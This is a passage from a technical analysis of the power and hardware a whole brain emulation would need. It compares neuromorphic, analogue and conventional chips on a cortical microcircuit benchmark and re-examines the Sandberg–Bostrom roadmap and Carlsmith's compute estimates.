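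Ordinary hardware has since become more energy-efficient than SpiNNaker 1. A single server now uses about half as much energy per event, an RTX 4090 about an eighth, and the IPUs about a fortieth, though the IPU comparison is the least like-for-like. Like neuromorphic chips, the IPU keeps memory beside its processors, but it has no special circuits for spikes. We think this is fairly good evidence that the placement of memory matters more than spike-specific hardware, at least for a circuit small enough to fit on a few chips.

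Newer neuromorphic chips might again be more efficient than ordinary hardware, but we found no energy measurement for SpiNNaker2 or Loihi 2 on the microcircuit. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as efficient as SpiNNaker 1. That would be roughly 0.06 µJ per event and 6 megawatts in the low case, only slightly better than the RTX 4090. Scholze and colleagues say the two generations' software is still too different for a fair comparison. In a tentative comparison, a SpiNNaker2 core processed 2.5 times as many events per second as a SpiNNaker 1 core, but with a simpler neuron model and smaller synapses.

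Loihi 2 has done well on other nervous systems. Wang and colleagues found that their fruit fly simulation ran orders of magnitude faster on it than on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* reports that the chip ran worm models 514 to 1,211 times faster than NEURON, a conventional simulator, at a little over half the power. But the largest worm model had only 302 neurons, so extrapolating to a circuit with 300 million synapses would be risky, especially when the comparison is with NEURON rather than the fastest code for graphics cards.

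### The analogue alternative

All the machines described so far calculate what a neuron would do. An analogue chip instead contains small electrical circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a neuron's do, so it has no equations to solve and no time steps. BrainScaleS-1, built at Heidelberg University, puts about 200,000 such neuron circuits and 43 million synapses on a single silicon wafer and typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the microcircuit for 53 minutes, or more than a year of model time, in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*.

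They put its energy at less than 0.012 µJ per event. This upper bound assumes that the whole system draws its worst-case power of 2 kilowatts. It is slightly below the IPU figure, even though it covers far more equipment and the wafer uses a 180-nanometre process from 1999. At that energy, the low case would take 1.2 megawatts.

However, the version that ran had only 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, less than 1% of the synapses in the full circuit. Each model neuron required several joined neuron circuits to have enough inputs, and limited wiring and imperfect mapping software left most of the wafer's synapses unused. The reported event rate also implies that each synapse received nearly seven spikes per model second, about twice as many as in the full circuit, which makes the energy per event look lower.

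Storage is again the main obstacle to scaling up. Each analogue synapse is a physical circuit, so even a fast one cannot stand in for others. Even if every synapse on every wafer were usable, the low case would need 2.3 million wafers. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 4.7 gigawatts, but they would emulate a year of brain activity in less than an hour.

The successor, BrainScaleS-2, uses a newer process but currently comes in much smaller units. Each chip has 131,072 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit alone would need over 2,000 chips. With the same number of synapses per chip, the low case would need about 760 million chips, nearly as many as we estimated earlier for ROLLS.

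The long-term case for analogue hardware is much stronger than these machines suggest. In *Finding a Roadmap to Achieve Large Neuromorphic Hardware Systems*, Jennifer Hasler and Bo Marr (2013) projected that a silicon version of the human cortex could run on less than 100 watts. At the event rate of our low case, 100 watts is 1 pJ per event, about 12,000 times less than the upper bound for BrainScaleS-1. Most emulations would not need a faster machine, so slower and denser analogue circuits could plausibly close part of that gap. But nobody has yet run a full microcircuit on analogue hardware, so we would treat the projection as a design target, not a basis for costing a machine.

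### Beyond one square millimetre

Half of each neuron's inputs come from outside its microcircuit, and the benchmark supplies these without sending any spikes over long distances. Multiplying the microcircuit's energy by 333,000 therefore treats those inputs as if they were local. It is hard to say how much energy the extra distance would add, but the IPU tests give some reason for concern. Spreading the same circuit over eight chips instead of four cut its speed from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. If each chip drew the same power as before, the energy per event would almost triple.

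Larger networks would give each chip more work to do, so the penalty might shrink. Rhodes and colleagues expect SpiNNaker's energy per event to stay roughly constant as networks grow, because its version of the microcircuit already spans several boards and its routers suit this kind of traffic. If they are right, neuromorphic machines could regain an advantage at a scale where ordinary accelerators spend most of their time communicating. The next larger benchmarks, which have at least ten times as many neurons, would be a useful test, but Schöfmann and colleagues say these would be hard to fit into their chips' memory.

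The benchmark's synapses also never change, so the results don't account for learning. On SpiNNaker 1, van Albada and colleagues report that a simple learning rule cuts the number of neurons a core can handle by a factor of seven, or by 2.5 when the work is divided better. An emulation that forms memories could therefore need several times as many cores.

In their 2025 Nature review, *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues emphasize sparse connections and activity for larger machines, but also call for a wider ecosystem of shared tools. SpiNNaker's history supports the call for tools, since software changes alone produced its tenfold improvement. Van Albada and colleagues had expected further optimization to fit the microcircuit onto about 320 cores and reduce the energy to 0.03 µJ per event, but the real-time version needed 4,840 cores and used 20 times as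 much energy per event.

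## The 2008 roadmap and the 2020 Carlsmith report in watts and machines

The estimates so far start from the energy a machine uses per spike, but two well-known studies start from the amount of arithmetic a brain would take, counted in floating-point operations (basic sums on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap to the technology, after a workshop in Oxford. Carlsmith reviewed the evidence again in 2020 and consulted more than 30 experts. The roadmap estimates that a network of simple spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is probably enough to match a brain. Most of that gap depends on whether a synapse requires any computation while no spike is arriving.

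### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which someone might model a brain, from a few hundred functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. For most of them they estimate the memory and arithmetic needed, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. These are the four levels around the middle of the debate:

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory | Arithmetic | Year, commodity computers | Year, supercomputers |
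|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 TB | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 8,000 TB | 10^18 FLOP/s | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion currents along each neuron's branches | 10,000 TB | 10^22 FLOP/s | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 1,000,000 TB | 10^25 FLOP/s | 2087 | 2044 |

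In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. John Fiala, who proposed the scale, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, while others thought the minimum was level 5. Carlsmith warns that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

All the machines in the earlier sections run level 4 models. Moving to level 5 adds only a quarter to the memory but multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000. Storing the brain model would therefore take about as many chips, but each chip would have to do far more arithmetic.

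### Errors in the table

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 operations per second for the spiking network is a tenth of what their assumptions imply. They assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 time steps per second, which multiply to 10^19. Carlsmith also noticed the inconsistency. The printed figure would be right for our low case of 10^14 synapses, or for one operation per update.

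The electrophysiology row seems to err in the other direction. It divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, short stretches that each have a single voltage, and allots each compartment 1,000 operations per millisecond. That is a million per second, or 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. The printed 10^22 comes from multiplying the operations per millisecond by 10,000 steps per second, although each step lasts only a tenth of a millisecond.

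The 2019 date is also too early by the roadmap's own prices. The supercomputer column starts from 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, the year the Roadrunner supercomputer reached that speed, but Roadrunner cost about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom give a separate formula for supercomputer prices, in which $1 million buys about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008 and ten times as much every 3.7 years. At that rate, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2026 and 10^19 in about 2030. The commodity date of 2042 is consistent with its own formula, and would move to about 2049 for 10^19 FLOP/s.

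Later prices fit the supercomputer formula surprisingly well. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, an accelerator chip for machine learning, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000, so $1 million would have bought 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020. The supercomputer formula predicts 1.8 × 10^16 for that year, and the commodity formula only about 2.6 × 10^14. The match is partly luck, because the V100 reaches its speed with less precise arithmetic than Roadrunner used and the price covers only the chip. Still, 10^18 FLOP/s would have cost $100 million in V100s in 2020, while the roadmap's table had it costing $1 million in 2019.

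### Heat and power in the roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom give their machines' prices in dollars but not their power consumption. Only one of the large simulations they list comes with a power figure. In that simulation, Christopher Johansson and Anders Lansner ran a model of the cortex with 200 billion synapses on a 120-kilowatt cluster, 11 times slower than real time. If power scales with synapse count, our low case would draw 60 megawatts at that speed and about 670 megawatts in real time.

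Sandberg and Bostrom warn about heat, citing a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis that expected it to become the main problem for massively parallel computers after another 10 to 20 years. A machine made mostly of memory might escape this limit, because unused memory stays cool. But they doubt that a brain emulation could benefit, since it would probably have to update most of its stored variables at every time step.

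Event-driven hardware is designed for the case where that last assumption is false. If a synapse needs processing only once a second, the hardware for a brain emulation would be mostly memory, as we also found when we scaled up TrueNorth and Hala Point.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest measuring progress in synaptic updates per second, because synapses account for most of the computing load. This is close to the measure neuromorphic engineers now use, but an update is the same as a synaptic event only if the simulation is event-driven. A time-driven simulation could use very little energy per update and still use a lot per event.

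Sandberg later added energy to the forecast in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with a level of detail (centred on electrophysiology), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and trends in computing, brain scanning and neuroscience. In half of the scenarios that succeed, the first emulation arrives by 2064. He then extended the historical improvement in computing per joule in the same way. Most of the successful scenarios need significantly more power than a brain, and some need more than the world's electricity production.

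The model leaves electricity out of the budget, so a project can succeed in it even if nobody could pay the power bill. It also treats energy efficiency and computing prices as unrelated, although better chips usually improve both. Sandberg acknowledges both simplifications. The first probably makes the arrival dates too early, mainly in scenarios where computing power is the last obstacle. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, chips have decades longer to improve, and some of the resulting emulations need very little power.

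### What Carlsmith estimated

Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. Any system that gives the right outputs counts, however it gets them. It doesn't need anyone's memories, and it may replace whole groups of neurons with something that takes less computing. An emulation of a particular person has little or none of this freedom.

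Carlsmith uses the V100 to illustrate how much more computing it could take to copy a system's mechanism than to match its output. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand it might budget one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that copying it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1/200,000 of that. If brains are anything like this, an emulation that models every synapse could need far more computing than a system that does the same work.

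His main estimate nevertheless counts synapses and spikes, as a way of finding an amount that is probably sufficient:

1. Between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.
2. Each event takes between 1 and 100 operations. The minimum is a single addition, of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The maximum covers an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar of 40 operations for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades, and leaves some margin.
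3. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Deciding when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of compute. With 10^11 neurons, the estimate ranges from 10^13 FLOP/s for a very simple threshold, checked every 10 milliseconds, to 10^17 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 operations per event for learning. He rounds to whole powers of ten, so his total is still 10^13 to 10^17. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

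He also tries to set an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one floating-point operation can stand in for each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

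Neither condition is certain, because a computer can in principle do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith is more persuaded by how much energy neurons use. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

The roadmap's printed figure of 10^22 for electrophysiology is above this limit, but the two don't conflict, because simulating a neuron's physics can easily take more arithmetic than the neuron contributes to any task.

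### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

With 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and one operation per event, Carlsmith's method gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Updating each synapse every millisecond instead gives 10^18, the figure in the roadmap. Carlsmith says that counting time steps would raise his starting point to between 10^17 and 10^18, and that his choice to count spikes "is doing a lot of work".

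Sandberg and Bostrom knew about event-driven simulation but doubted that it would help in a densely connected network. They compare two costs, which in simplified form are:

time-driven cost = neurons × steps per second × cost of updating a neuron + synaptic events × cost of delivering a spike

event-driven cost = synaptic events × (cost of updating a neuron + cost of managing the queue of spikes)

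A neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so an event-driven program updates it about 10,000 times a second. A time-driven program with 0.1-millisecond steps updates it equally often and doesn't need to keep a queue. In our low case, with about 1,200 synapses per neuron, spikes arrive about every 0.9 milliseconds. Event-driven updating then reduces the number of updates by a factor of eight compared with 0.1-millisecond steps, but saves almost nothing compared with 1-millisecond steps.

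This is a good argument about neurons, but it doesn't affect the saving at synapses, because even the time-driven formula processes a synapse only when a spike arrives. SpiNNaker divides the work in the same way. With 1-millisecond steps and 10 operations per update or delivery, the time-driven formula gives about 10^16 FLOP/s for the roadmap's numbers, roughly a thousandth of the 10^19 that the factors in the roadmap's table imply.

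The saving depends on being able to update a synapse when a spike arrives and account for all the time since its last update. This is easy if the synapse's state fades at a known rate, since one calculation covers the whole gap. It is harder if the synapse also responds to voltage or chemistry in the receiving cell between spikes, as in some models of learning. Sandberg and Bostrom add that simulation would require much more computation if it included direct electrical connections between neurons, which pass signals even when there is no spike.

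### From FLOP/s to watts

The V100 draws 300 watts at 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3 pJ per operation. The table applies this rate and the $10,000 price to the estimates above.

| Arithmetic | Basis | V100s | Power | Chip price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Carlsmith, probably enough for human tasks | 10 | 3 kW | $100,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Roadmap, spiking network as printed | 10,000 | 3 MW | $100 million |
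| 10^19 FLOP/s | Roadmap, spiking network corrected | 100,000 | 30 MW | $1 billion |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | Roadmap, electrophysiology corrected | 10 million | 3 GW | $100 billion |
| 10^22 FLOP/s | Roadmap, electrophysiology as printed | 100 million | 30 GW | $1 trillion |

The V100 dates from 2017, and newer accelerators do considerably more arithmetic per joule. A chip ten times as efficient would cut every power figure tenfold, but that correction is small compared with the differences between rows and the error from using peak speed.

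A V100 can read about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it reaches its peak speed only if it performs about 100 operations on every byte it reads. This suits multiplying large tables of numbers, the main work in machine learning, but not processing synaptic events, because the chip has to fetch a synapse, typically 4 bytes, to do as little as one addition. At 4 bytes and one addition per event, it could process at most 2.5 × 10^11 events per second, or 1/400 of its peak arithmetic rate. Each event would use about 1,200 pJ instead of 3.

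Supercomputers show a similar imbalance. AI Impacts, a research group whose work Carlsmith describes, looked at how eight top machines performed on a test that follows links through a large random network, a fair stand-in for passing spikes between neurons. The machines had 500 to 600 FLOP/s of arithmetic for each link they could follow per second. At that ratio, a computer that could handle the 10^14 events per second of our low case would have more than 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, most of it idle.

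Measured simulations use even more energy per event. The RTX 4090, a newer chip than the V100, used 74,000 pJ per event when simulating the cortical microcircuit, counting the whole workstation. Emulating a high-case brain would take 3 kilowatts based on the V100's peak arithmetic speed, 1.2 megawatts based on its memory bandwidth, and 74 megawatts based on the RTX 4090 measurement. We trust the last figure most, although better software could lower it.

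Memory capacity also raises the first figure. Ten V100s can perform Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but each holds only about 30 gigabytes. He calculates that storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which would draw 1 to 10 megawatts at full power. With the roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse, the high case would need about 270,000 chips and 80 megawatts.

### What more detail would cost

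Learning is the most obvious omission from the lower estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom compare an emulation whose synapses never change to a confused patient who cannot form new memories. They expect that a single weight per synapse is too simple and that a handful of variables would cover most of what real synapses do. One such model lets changes at several speeds interact so that new memories don't erase old ones. Carlsmith gives a very rough range of 2 to 30 times the arithmetic for this model.

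On a neuromorphic machine, the extra storage may matter more than the extra arithmetic. The roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse is twice what we assumed for SpiNNaker2, and would raise the high case from 2 million chips to 4 million. The low case would still need 570,000 chips, because the number of neurons determines the total in that case.

Chemical signals that spread beyond a single synapse would probably add less. Carlsmith notes that they are slow and usually reach many cells at once. A nerve ending may release one packet of neuropeptides, a common class of these signals, for about every 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and some of them respond to synapses, though often over seconds. Updating 10^11 glia ten times a second would take 10^12 updates a second, or 1% of the synaptic events in our low case. But each update could be much more complicated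 than a synaptic event, and nobody knows which of these processes an emulation could safely leave out.

Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches would increase the power needed far more. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about one compartment per synapse, and on our corrected reading of their table, each compartment needs a million operations per second. At one spike per synapse per second, each event would need a million operations, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. Even at the V100's peak efficiency, each event would use 3 million pJ, so the low case would draw 300 megawatts and the high case 3 gigawatts.

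Almost all of that work goes on whether or not a spike arrives, so emulating a brain that spiked less would save hardly any power, and event-driven chips would lose most of their advantage. Energy per event could still be calculated by dividing the power by the number of events, but it would be of little use for estimating the hardware.

There may be ways to get the same behaviour with less computation. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron, and its predictions were very accurate. Carlsmith estimates that the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain, so this particular shortcut saves no computation over the corrected electrophysiology figure. However, it does use dense arithmetic, which accelerators handle well.

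Analogue circuits could in principle save much more. Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, notes that an analogue circuit can add two numbers by joining two currents in one wire, and can multiply them with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. In a detailed emulation, this advantage would apply continuously in every compartment, but each compartment would need its own physical circuit.
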